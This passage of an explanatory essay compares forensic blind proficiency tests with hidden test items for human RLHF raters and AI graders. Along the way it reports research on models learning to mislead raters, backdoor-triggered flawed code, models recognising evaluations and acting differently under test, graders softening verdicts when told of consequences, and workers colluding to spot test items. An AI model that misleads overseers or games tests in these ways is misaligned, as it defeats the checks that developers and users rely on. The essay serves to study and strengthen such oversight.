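| The testers made the sample wrongly | Test what is left of it | None |
| The examiner made a slip, such as swapping two digits | The notes are right and the report is wrong | A sample of similar reports |
| The examiner was poorly trained | A more experienced examiner reviews the work | That examiner's cases of the same kind |
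| The examiner cut corners on purpose | The instrument's original data do not match the file | All of that examiner's cases |
| The method is weak | Other examiners who follow it make the same error | Everyone's cases with similar evidence |

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard Houston is accredited under, requires a laboratory to consider whether a fault affected earlier results and, where necessary, to notify customers and recall reports.

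A single failed test is good reason to check earlier cases. If 1 case in 20 is a mock case and a fault affects real and mock cases equally often, it will on average have spoiled 19 real cases before it spoils a mock one. The average is the same whether the fault affects every case or one in a hundred, because a rare fault takes longer to show up. The actual number varies widely by chance, from none to about 70. A laboratory that corrects the method without checking earlier cases may leave the courts with wrong reports.

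The dates of mock cases can narrow the search. Hundl and colleagues give the example of a refrigerator that fails while it holds both real and mock samples. The laboratory can compare the mock results with the known answers to judge whether the failure damaged the real samples.

### Two faults that Houston fixed

Hundl and colleagues describe two changes that followed reviews of completed mock cases. In one case, an analyst copied text messages from a phone by hand and captured only part of them because of their format. The laboratory rewrote its procedure to describe manual copying in more detail.

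In the other case, the laboratory missed a request to check a drug envelope for fingerprints. Officers tick a box on the envelope when they want the packaging checked, and the drug section's supervisor is supposed to see the tick and enter a request. The analyst then confirms that the request exists before starting work. Both missed the tick, and the analyst went ahead with the drug analysis, so nobody could carry out the fingerprint request. The evidence technicians who deliver the envelopes now look for the tick as well.

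A third checker will catch some oversights but, like the first two, has to notice a small mark and may assume the others have seen it. The check would be harder to skip if the supervisor had to record "ticked" or "not ticked" on a form for every envelope.

An announced test would probably have exposed neither fault, because it does not come in a police envelope or on a used phone with years of ordinary messages. The laboratory's pass rate did not show them either, since Hundl and colleagues count all 901 completed cases as satisfactory. The faults came to light only because staff read the files as well as checking the answers. Hundl and colleagues do not say whether the laboratory went back to real cases involving phones with the same message format, or envelopes with a tick that nobody had acted on. Either fault could have mattered to a defendant, for instance if the missing messages supported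 an alibi.

### Telling the lawyers

American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to give the defence evidence that could help it, including evidence that casts doubt on a witness. That duty may cover a failed hidden test if the examiner is going to testify, so the laboratory needs to tell prosecutors about the failure for them to be able to disclose it.

Test results can affect a trial. Mejia and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which mock jurors' estimates of the chance that a defendant had left a fingerprint depended on the examiner's test results. *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Evidence* (Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, 2020) reports three studies and concludes that the results of hidden tests can help jurors weigh the evidence, especially when a defence lawyer draws attention to them.

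Houston publishes its results on its website. Many participants in Pittsburgh doubted that their jurisdictions would allow this, and Mejia and colleagues think a programme can be useful without publication. That may be true for quality control, but a laboratory that discloses only its failures gives courts a distorted picture. A lawyer who hears only about an error cannot tell whether it was one in 10 tests or one in 200. Routinely disclosing the full record, including the number of tests and the share of inconclusive answers, is fairer to both examiners and defendants.

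## Hidden test items for people who rate AI answers

AI companies pay *raters* to judge their models' answers by marking them right or wrong, scoring them, or choosing the better of two. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, developers use these judgements to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Raters' random errors partly cancel out over thousands of judgements. But if many raters overlook the same kind of mistake, the reward model learns to reward it and the chatbot learns to make it. This can affect everyone who uses the chatbot, whereas a false match in a forensic report harms the people in one case.

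### Gold items

Online platforms that split large jobs among many paid workers already run a form of blind test. They mix *gold items*, questions with known answers, into each worker's ordinary queue. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, call this the most common way of checking quality in such work. They list what a good set of gold items needs, citing a 2011 paper by Oleson and colleagues:

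- The set is small, because experts have to write the answers and the platform pays workers for questions that add nothing to the data.
- A worker rarely or never sees the same item twice.
- Each item has one objective, unambiguous answer.
- No option is right much more often than the others, so workers do not come to expect it.
- The items resemble the rest of the work.

A small set runs out quickly, so the first requirement conflicts with the others. Oleson's team proposed *programmatic gold*, in which software generates many gold items from a few that people wrote.

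One job that Checco and colleagues analysed began with a quiz of ten questions, eight of them gold. Each later page had ten questions, one of them gold. Workers whose accuracy fell below 70% faced rejection. In a job the researchers ran themselves, workers who got a gold question wrong immediately saw the right answer and a lower accuracy score.

A short gold test often misjudges people. Suppose workers must get at least 70% of ten gold items right. A worker who gets 80% of such items right in the long run has a 12% chance of failing and losing the work, and one who gets only 60% right has a 38% chance of passing. With 50 gold items, these chances drop to about 3% and 10%.

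Houston's laboratory uses blind tests to learn how often its reports are wrong, while platforms use gold items mainly to remove careless workers and bots, and easy items are enough for that. But gold items need an unambiguous answer, so they leave out the hardest questions. A high gold score can therefore overstate a rater's accuracy on the rest of the queue, just as easy commercial tests overstate the accuracy of firearms examiners.

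Some platforms show workers which items are gold. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports experiments on tasks where workers choose how much effort to put in, such as marking the objects in an image. Quality held up significantly better when workers faced open tests both before they started and regularly afterwards than with either alone. Warnings and bonuses tied to the results improved it further. This is good evidence that open tests can keep people careful, but like any announced test, they don't show how carefully people work when they don't know they are being tested.

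### Workers who compare notes

A job usually has far fewer gold items than ordinary questions, so the same gold items come up repeatedly. A single worker cannot notice this if the platform shows each item to a worker only once, but workers who compare the items they have seen can work out which ones are probably gold.

Checco and colleagues built a tool that does this and replayed the records of real jobs as if every worker had used it. They assumed workers would answer properly only when the tool flagged a question. These simulated workers could skip half or more of the questions and stay above the 70% cut-off.

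Real workers behaved better in a live trial with 244 people. When the tool marked every gold item correctly, workers spent longer on those items, but their accuracy on the other questions did not fall and may have risen. The researchers suggest that workers may have felt less strain because they could see the checks. When the tool was unreliable, workers did about as well as those without it. But workers knew the tool came from the people who had set the task, which gave them a good reason not to cheat with it. The trial is therefore weak evidence about workers who share such a tool among themselves.

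The countermeasures are expensive or weak. Raising the share of gold items in one of the jobs from 4.4% to 12.4% would have increased its cost by about 54%. Showing the least-used gold items first made no significant difference. Giving every worker new gold items would be close to ideal, but those items take careful design. Keeping the same workers for longer also helps, because a job then needs fewer entry quizzes and shows each gold item fewer times.

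### Questions without a right answer

Much rating work asks which of two answers a person prefers, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that such questions often have no true answer. It lists the usual ways of checking raters, including gold items and measures of how often raters agree. If quality is too low, developers commonly retrain the raters or discard the poor data. Measuring agreement, like blind verification in a forensic laboratory, can miss errors because two people can make the same mistake.

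Researchers have found partial ways to test raters when a task has no known correct answer. Checco and colleagues mention a 2008 proposal by Kittur, Chi and Suh to pair a subjective task with a checkable question that takes as much effort to answer properly as the task itself. For example, a rater who compares two summaries of an article might also have to say which one gives the wrong date. Testers can also check for consistency, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. However, a rater can pass this check and still be consistently wrong.

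A tester can also create an item with a known right answer by copying a sound AI answer and deliberately adding an error, called a *planted fault*. If the two versions are otherwise identical and the fault is serious, the rater should prefer the original. The pair tests whether the rater notices the fault, but not how they weigh accuracy against politeness or length. The same approach would suit safety labelling, in which raters decide whether an answer breaks a written policy. Clear violations make better test items than borderline cases, which mostly test how the rater interprets the policy.

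Some raters may ask a chatbot to judge the answers for them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project that collected preference judgements from both people and AI models. The guideline for human raters included sentences about using language models, which the researchers removed before giving the same guideline to the models.

Hidden test items may not expose a rater who copies a chatbot's verdicts. On some tasks, that rater may even score higher than an honest colleague. This matters little to a developer who only wants correct labels, but it matters more to one who wants people to check a model independently, because the chatbot may have the same blind spots as the model being rated.

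### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's answers

By 2024, AI models had beaten paid human reviewers at finding planted faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in code. To make the training material, contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, then explained each bug as if they had just caught it in a review.

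The contractors also had an AI critic, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find.

The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per answer. They could run the code and look things up, but both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people wrote fewer comments. Some reviewers also lacked knowledge of particular programming libraries, and some bugs were hard. The researchers accept that some people could surely beat the models.

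The critics also reported many more problems that did not exist or did not matter. People who worked with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. A test that counted only the bugs caught would have favoured whoever reported the most problems, so a rater's hidden items need to include sound answers too.

OpenAI also rechecked answers, mostly not about code, that one rater had called "flawless". A second rater working without help found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in only 6% of them. Where CriticGPT reported problems, a rater who saw its comments agreed in 24% of cases that there was a problem that serious. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, and raters may have deferred to its comments as forensic verifiers defer to the first examiner. Still, the result suggests that two raters can miss the same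 fault.

OpenAI has since trained a code reviewer alongside its later models gpt-5-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-max. The 2024 critics were given only short pieces of code, while this reviewer can look through an entire code repository and run programs. It automatically checks every code change that OpenAI's engineers propose. OpenAI prioritizes avoiding false alarms over catching every bug, so that engineers find the reviewer practical to use.

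### Which forensic steps carry over

Realistic test items are easier to make for raters than for firearms examiners. A rater sees text on a screen, so nobody has to invent a crime, pack an envelope or find an officer to make a request. Raters can still recognise a test item from its text, for example if an edited answer changes style halfway through. To check that planted bugs were not trivial to detect, McAleese and colleagues trained AI models to tell tampered code from sound code. Small models struggled and larger ones did better, but the larger ones may have recognised the bugs rather than signs of editing. A tester could distinguish these explanations by making harmless edits to some sound answers. If raters flag these more often than untouched answers, the edits are noticeable.

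Test items also have to stay out of the training data, just as Houston's mock cartridge cases stay out of the national ballistics network. If a rater approves a planted fault and the judgement goes into training, the reward model learns to reward the fault. Software can prevent this by marking test items in a way raters cannot see and removing them after the rater has finished, which leaves no part of the rater's work untested.

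Having separate people prepare the test items matters as much here as in a laboratory. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically rated their own critiques more generously than independent raters did, and nobody rated their own work for the final evaluation. Raters may also learn which items look odd if they can ask about individual tasks in a shared chat channel, as OpenAI's contractors could. The people who prepare the tests should follow that channel but not discuss test items in it.

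People who prepare test items also make mistakes, as they did in Houston. An answer that one rater called flawless may contain a fault that rater missed, so a tester who uses it as a flawless item may be wrong. A second person should review each disagreement before it counts against the rater being tested, who may be right.

Hiding test items at a fixed rate works better for raters than for firearms examiners. At 5%, a rater who judges 500 answers a week sees 25 hidden items, while a Houston firearms examiner leads about one mock case a year. If 10 of the 25 items contain a planted fault, they raise the share of faulty answers in the queue by at most two percentage points, which the rater is unlikely to notice.

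**Scoring "can't tell"** works for raters only if the form offers that answer, and many rating tasks force a choice. A tester who adds the option has to include it on every item, because using it only on test items would reveal which ones they are. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's table would also suit raters, with one row for sound items and one for faulty ones.

How a company pays raters who are unsure also affects their answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged programs and stated their confidence. At full confidence, they earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, they earned $4 or $2. Answering "unsure" always earned $2. Someone with an even chance of being right would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, but $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers deliberately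 discouraged "unsure" and warned readers not to treat the stated confidence as true probabilities.

Statisticians have payment rules that reward honesty instead. Let *q* be the confidence that a rater gave to the verdict that turned out to be right, and pay

$9 × (1 − (1 − *q*)²)

A rater who is 50% sure of an answer now earns $6.75 for saying so and $4.50 on average for claiming certainty. A developer can pay this way only for items with a known answer, but raters don't know which items those are, so they have a reason to be honest on every item.

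**When a rater misses a hidden test item**, the developer should look for the cause, as forensic laboratories do. Platforms tend to drop anyone who falls below a cut-off, but a worker who misses several gold items may lack a particular kind of knowledge, as OpenAI's reviewers did with some Python libraries. A developer could send those tasks to someone else and keep the rater for other work. A miss is also a reason to have a second person judge similar answers that the rater has recently approved. This takes less work than reopening a criminal case if the developer does it before training, because correcting a label afterwards does not undo what the model has learned from it.

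Raters should know that hidden items exist, what share of the queue they make up and what happens if they miss one. Checco and colleagues point out that a crowdworker's pay and future work can depend on how they answer a few gold questions. Salaried forensic examiners have more protection.

### One rater over ten weeks

Suppose a rater judges 500 answers a week, including 25 hidden items, of which 10 contain planted faults and 15 are sound. In the first week, the rater catches 7 of the 10 faults. The table shows the 95% confidence interval, the range of long-run catch rates reasonably compatible with that result.

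| | Planted faults | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, one week | 10 | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| One rater, ten weeks | 100 | 70 | 60% to 79% |
| Twenty raters, one week | 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |

After one week, the tester cannot tell a rater who catches two faults in five from one who catches nine in ten. After ten weeks, the result is precise enough to be useful, but only if the rater's skill and the difficulty of the faults stayed about the same. The last row gives the team's average, which is little guide to any one rater's skill. It also applies only if everyone got different items. If all twenty raters saw the same ten faults, one unusually hard fault could lower the whole team's score, much as one awkward gun can distort a laboratory's results.

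Giving every rater different items would require 200 new planted faults a week. If each took an hour to make (an invented figure), the work would take five people full time. Giving each fault to four raters would cut this to little more than one person's work, but raters would have more chance to compare notes.

Hidden items can also show how many faults reach the training data. Suppose that over the ten weeks the rater wrongly flags about 5% of the sound hidden items. In a typical week, the rater flags 50 of the 475 real answers. If *F* is the number of real answers that contain a fault, then

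0.70 × *F* + 0.05 × (475 − *F*) = 50

so *F* is about 40. The rater has caught 28 of these faults, missed 12, and flagged 22 sound answers by mistake. If the true catch rate is anywhere from 60% to 79%, the number missed is between about 7 and 19. Without the hidden items, the developer would see 50 flags and have no idea how many faults the rater had missed.

### When real faults are harder to see

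The estimate of 12 missed faults holds only if the rater catches real faults as often as planted ones. Testers have to know the true answer, so they can plant only faults they understand. The faults left in a trained model may be harder to spot, because RLHF rewards whatever raters approve.

To measure this effect, Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs and rewarded it when a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this reward to imitate their raters, who usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training, and had ten minutes for each.

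After training, the model's programs were hardly more often correct, but raters approved them 14 percentage points more often. Raters approved 29.6% of the wrong programs before the training and 47.9% afterwards, even though they spent slightly longer on each program. The wrong programs had become harder to read and could pass every test that a rater wrote. When the researchers trained a model to answer questions about long stories, raters also accepted its wrong answers more often.

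Wen and colleagues also tried a detector for signs of bad code in a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used a similar detector on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared, and the detector distinguished flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues' version did little better than chance on the model that had learned from approval. A hidden test made only of planted faults could give similarly false reassurance about raters.

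Other researchers dispute how typical this model was. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code behind the experiments in a 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). In the story task, the training software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have known the right answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions, and the reward model had not seen the stories at all. When the critics supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised the newer model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that it was learning to mislead the reward model. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The critics did not rerun that task or repeat the human study, and they agree that the underlying risk is plausible.

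The critique is a strong reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF makes raters this much worse, but it does not change how the raters judged these programs. The same people, with the same time limit, caught about 70% of one model's faults and 52% of another's. A catch rate therefore applies only to a particular rater and source of faults, whatever made the second model's programs harder to judge.

In the worked example, suppose the rater catches 70% of planted faults but only 52% of the model's own faults. With the same 50 flags, about 56 real answers would contain a fault and the rater would have missed 27 of them, more than twice the earlier estimate. The rater's score on hidden items would be the same in both cases.

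Testers can use a model's own mistakes instead of planting faults, but they have to find the mistakes first. McAleese and colleagues used bugs that raters had caught in ChatGPT's answers. These were more natural than the planted bugs but typically easier to spot, because a rater had already found each one.

Automatic tests can find faults that no rater has noticed. In another of OpenAI's experiments, ChatGPT attempted hard programming problems many times, and a test suite sorted the attempts into passes and failures. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct program from a pair, without running either. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and comments from an AI critic did not help significantly.

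Such pairs would make good hidden items because they contain the model's own faults, so nobody has to guess what will fool a rater. But they exist only where a computer can check the answer. For other kinds of answer, developers can ask several people to judge each one without a time limit. Three to five people working this way settled the correct answers to the story questions that Wen and colleagues used. Testers can then hide the judged answers among those given to raters who have only a few minutes for each. These items can include faults that people miss when they hurry, but not faults that careful readers also miss.

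## Hidden test items for AI models that grade answers

Developers also use AI models to rate answers, because a model can judge thousands in the time a person needs for a few. A *model grader* receives a prompt containing the question, one or two answers and a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer must do. It returns a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two answers. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, monitor products and train other models. Graders approve some wrong answers and reject some right ones. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most developers still treat the verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections.

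### Thousands of test items, and no memory of them

The human rater in the earlier example needed ten weeks to judge 100 planted faults, but a model grader can judge 1,000 within hours. If it caught 700 of them, the 95% interval for its long-run catch rate would be about 67% to 73%, compared with 60% to 79% for the rater.

An AI grader normally does not remember earlier items, so a tester can reuse them and can submit both a sound answer and a copy with one planted fault. A human grader who saw both would guess that it was a test. The items stay useful until they enter the training data of a later grader.

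Testing a model repeatedly on the same item adds less evidence than the number of runs suggests. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a blinded test in which researchers planted one flaw in each of 24 medical prediction models. A language model tried to find each flaw three times and succeeded in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three attempts at each flaw always agreed, so the study had only 24 independent results, and the 95% interval for the success rate ran from 80% to 99%. The model missed one flaw all three times, and that flaw was the smallest of its kind. Similarly, 10,000 verdicts on 50 items give little evidence of how a grader performs on other items.

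An audit result also applies only to one model with one prompt. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, present a tool that edits answers, prompts and rubrics in controlled ways and records whether the verdict changes. In one run, when they changed only the order of the rubric's criteria, the score from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, moved by more than a point out of ten on 15.9% of items, compared with 4.0% when they repeated the original prompt. A developer who rewrites a prompt needs to repeat the audit.

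### Planted faults that graders missed

Hassell and colleagues planted faults in answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and asked three graders whether each answer and its reasoning were correct. Two models wrote the faults, which is why the table gives ranges.

| Grader | Accuracy on the original answers | Planted faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97% | 45–59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 32–51% |
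| Gemma 3 4B (a small model) | 90–91% | 90–91% |

A grader can therefore agree with the answer key almost every time and still miss half the planted faults, possibly because an error in the reasoning can leave the final number right. The graders also missed faults when they scored 250 longer conversations from 1 to 10. GPT-5.6 Luna did not lower its score for 35% to 37% of the faulty versions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not for 31% to 35%.

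Some of these misses may come from invalid test items, because one model wrote the planted faults and another checked them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a manual check of 40 errors that a model had planted in scientific papers. The researchers judged 33 to be real errors, five ambiguous and two not errors. If the maths items were equally unreliable, a perfect grader would appear to miss up to 17.5% of the faults, still far fewer than these graders missed.

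Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had people check the items instead. The researchers edited sentences from scientific writing so that they claimed more than the evidence supported, for example by deleting a "may". Three annotators, who did not know which version was edited, judged whether the claim had become stronger. The researchers kept 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 harmless ones, such as changes in word order.

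Seven AI graders changed their verdict on only 32% of the edits that mattered, and on 5.5% of the harmless ones. Among edits that made a claim overstated, they changed their verdict on 44.5% of the 31 that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "most", but on only 21% of the 48 that removed a hedge. The best grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56% of all the edits that mattered. All seven were fairly small or cheap models, so stronger ones may do better.

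In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) made seven copies of one data science project, planted a different error in each, and had seven graders mark every copy three times. The graders included newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

| Planted error | Average mark |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Made-up data presented as a download | 14% |
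| An adjustment described in the paper but missing from the model | 90% |
| Wrong main result in the headline | 92% |
| Test script that tests nothing | 92% |
| Wrong source named for the data | 93% |
| Causal claim from a model that shows only an association | 93% |
| Reference to a table that does not exist | 95% |

Under the rubric, any project built on made-up data gets zero, and six of the graders applied that rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave all eight versions 100%. The other errors hardly changed the mark, but the graders may still have noticed them. The rubric has 26 criteria, so an error that affects one criterion can lower the mark by only a few points, and the same grader's marks for the same project varied by almost four points when it was marked again. To find out whether a grader noticed an error, a tester would have to read the score and comment on the affected criterion. The results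 come from a single project.

Model graders were missing planted faults in 2024 too. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), researchers planted 528 faults in long answers and counted how often each model lowered its score. Llama 3 70B did so for 108 faults (20%), Claude 3 Opus for 140 (27%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 206 (39%). Gemini penalised 83 of 91 answers made incoherent, but only 18 of 100 with spelling errors. OpenAI's CriticGPT did much better on code the same year, but it had been trained for that job. The faults in these studies differ too much to show how fast graders are improving.

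### Missing steps and false alarms

Omissions are especially hard for graders to detect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports how the detection rate for omitted reasoning steps changed with the instructions. The last two columns apply the reported rates to a hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers, 100 of which omit a step.

| Instructions to the grader | Omissions caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged | Caught in the batch | False alarms in the batch |
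|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 31% | 20% | 31 | 180 |
| With a list of fault types | 79% | 20% | 79 | 180 |
| Aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% | 90 | 450 |

The list of fault types clearly improves the grader, which catches far more omissions with no more false alarms. The third prompt catches 11 more but adds 270 false alarms. It would still rank first in an audit that measured only the share of faults caught.

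A grader can also report faults that do not exist. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find planted errors, some of them absurd, in academic papers, first one paper at a time and then in batches. The model also reported absurd insertions that were in none of the papers, such as a "telepathic squirrel". Parekh and colleagues recommend checking every reported fault against the text and limiting the size of batches. Hidden items should therefore reach the grader in batches of the same size as its ordinary work.

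### Copies of a grader share its mistakes

The equivalent of blind verification is to have a second copy of the grader judge the same answer without seeing the first verdict. This is easy to do, but the copy has the same training and tends to make the same mistakes.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, give the example of a system that answers questions by querying a database. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The system counts the rows that name the state in the location column and returns 2. The true answer is 213, but the system misses most of the sites because staff stopped filling in that column years ago. Five copies of the model could all make this mistake and agree on 2.

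Agreement between copies is still useful. Venkat and Anjali sampled five answers to each question from GPT-5.1 and found that agreement among them predicted correctness better than a separate model asked to criticise the answer. Comparing answers exposes mistakes that a model makes only on some attempts, but not a misreading that it makes every time.

A second review by a different model finds somewhat more new problems than a second review by the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of the problems that either reported, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. If each review lists ten problems, a second review by the same model adds about three new ones, and a review by a different model adds four or five.

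Studies disagree about how far to trust a panel of different graders. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that graders from different companies were about as correlated as graders from the same one. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% to 21%.

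Whether that overlap is low depends on the graders' error rates. The figure may be the errors that two graders share divided by all the errors that either makes. In that case, two graders that each err on 10% of items, independently of each other, would overlap by about 5%, so 16% to 21% would show that they share many mistakes. If each erred on 30% of items, they would overlap by about 18% through chance alone.

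People with time to work through the items can provide a stronger check than a panel of models. *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems, used three AI models from different developers to screen 150 problem templates. After revisions, the models passed 147, but human experts then reviewed these and rejected 15 (10%) by majority vote. *EngTrace* also planted 20 defects among the templates. Three experts reviewed each defect and rejected it every time (60 of 60 reviews). The experts solved an example of every template by hand and knew that some defects were planted, so this shows what careful checkers can do, not how raters perform in routine work.

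A grader should not be the only judge of its own answers. In Alexander's study, models scored their own projects about nine percentage points higher than other models did.

### Whether a grader can recognise a test

Houston's firearms examiners seemed to answer "inconclusive" more often when they recognised a test. AI models can often recognise tests too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

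Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit because they asked the question outright, and a model might never raise it unprompted. Developers therefore also look for cases where a model mentions being tested without being asked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentioned being tested in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in tests that tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A forensic examiner may also suspect a test and keep quiet.

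Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Researchers can measure the effect by telling the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) reran an experiment on bias with a sentence at the start of each prompt stating that it was part of an evaluation. The paper's reasoning was that a model that already assumed it was in a test would behave the same with or without the sentence. A developer can run such a comparison on the same items in a day, whereas Houston's firearms section would need about six years.

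The closest evidence on graders comes from *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), in which three graders labelled the same 1,520 answers safe or unsafe under four prompts. One prompt was neutral, and each of the others added a sentence about what the scores would lead to, such as retraining the model that wrote the answers. The largest shift was in a version of DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful answers under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to a public release. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgements.

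Gupta and colleagues call the leniency systematic because 58 of 72 comparisons showed either a softer verdict or no change. Counting "no change" as support inflates the total, and the comparisons reuse the same answers, so the pattern is less certain than their significance test suggests. Still, one sentence in the prompt could move the result by almost ten points, so a hidden item must come with exactly the prompt the grader gets in ordinary work.

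The comparison with forensic examiners fails in three ways:

- **Ordinary work:** An examiner's routine work is real cases, but a model grader's is already evaluation, so the scores that Li and colleagues report do not show whether it can pick out planted items among ordinary answers.
- **Motive:** Examiners may be cautious in a test to protect their careers, but any change in a grader's verdicts would need a different explanation, such as habits that it learned in training.
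- **Spread:** One examiner may spot a clue that colleagues miss. Every copy of a grader can react to the same clue, so one careless edit could spoil thousands of items.

Keeping hidden items rare makes it somewhat harder for a grader to do well on them alone. Suppose that a grader could recognise hidden items as well as the best model in Li and colleagues' study recognised tests, and that its test-likelihood scores for hidden and real items followed bell curves of equal width. If it flagged 80% of the hidden items as tests, it would also flag about 19% of the real ones. With one hidden item in 20, fewer than one in five flagged items would be hidden, so any extra care with flagged items would go mostly to real answers.

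### What a sound audit would report

The main result of an audit should be a table like this one, with invented figures.

| Hidden items | Number | Rejected | Approved | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 400 | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Missing step | 400 | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| Overstated claim | 400 | 38% | 50% | 12% |
| Sound answer with a harmless edit | 400 | 7% | 88% | 5% |
| Sound answer, untouched | 400 | 6% | 90% | 4% |

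**Error rates by type of fault** are more useful than an average. This grader catches 64% of the planted faults overall, but it would catch only 48% of the faults in real answers if 70% of those were overstated claims, 20% missing steps and 10% wrong calculations. Results from one kind of task may also not carry over to another. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reports that graders that were stable when labelling answers safe or unsafe became much less reliable when scoring them on a scale.

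A report should give the share of "can't tell" verdicts for sound answers as well as faulty ones. The system that Venkat and Anjali studied withheld answers when its confidence was low. On one set of 1,034 questions, its original rules withheld 49% of the correct answers, and revised rules withheld 8.8%. A report that covered only wrong answers would have left out these figures.

The last two rows of the table can provide evidence that the items pass for real ones. The grader rejects edited and unedited sound answers at nearly the same rate, so it does not seem to react to editing itself. With 400 items in each row, a true gap of about four percentage points is still possible.

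A second check is to show a model one test item and one real item and ask which looks more real. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) calls the share of comparisons in which the model picks the test item the *realism win rate*. If the model cannot tell the items apart, the rate should be near 50%. The researchers included sessions with misbehaviour among the real ones, so that misbehaviour alone would not reveal a test. Anyone testing graders should likewise include real answers with known faults. The grader itself should also make these comparisons, because a different model may miss clues that the grader detects.

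**The number of items** should count each item once, even if it is run several times. With 400 independent items, each rate in the table has a margin of error of at most about five percentage points. Few reports give such margins, according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says a report should also state which sources of random variation a margin covers, such as the choice of items or differences between runs.

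The report also needs the grader's exact prompt and model version, the results of a human check on a sample of the planted faults, and the name of the model whose answers the grader judged. Catch rates depend on the model being judged, as they do for human raters. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports that a fixed checker misses more errors as the model it checks improves, because the remaining errors are subtler.

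Suppose models A and B both answer 20% of questions wrongly. The grader approves 95% of right answers from either model, but catches 80% of A's wrong answers and only 60% of B's. It will then approve 80% of A's answers and 84% of B's. The developer would conclude that B is four percentage points better, although the two are equally accurate. To avoid this, the developer has to plant faults in answers from both models, or collect known errors from each, and measure the grader's catch rate for each model.
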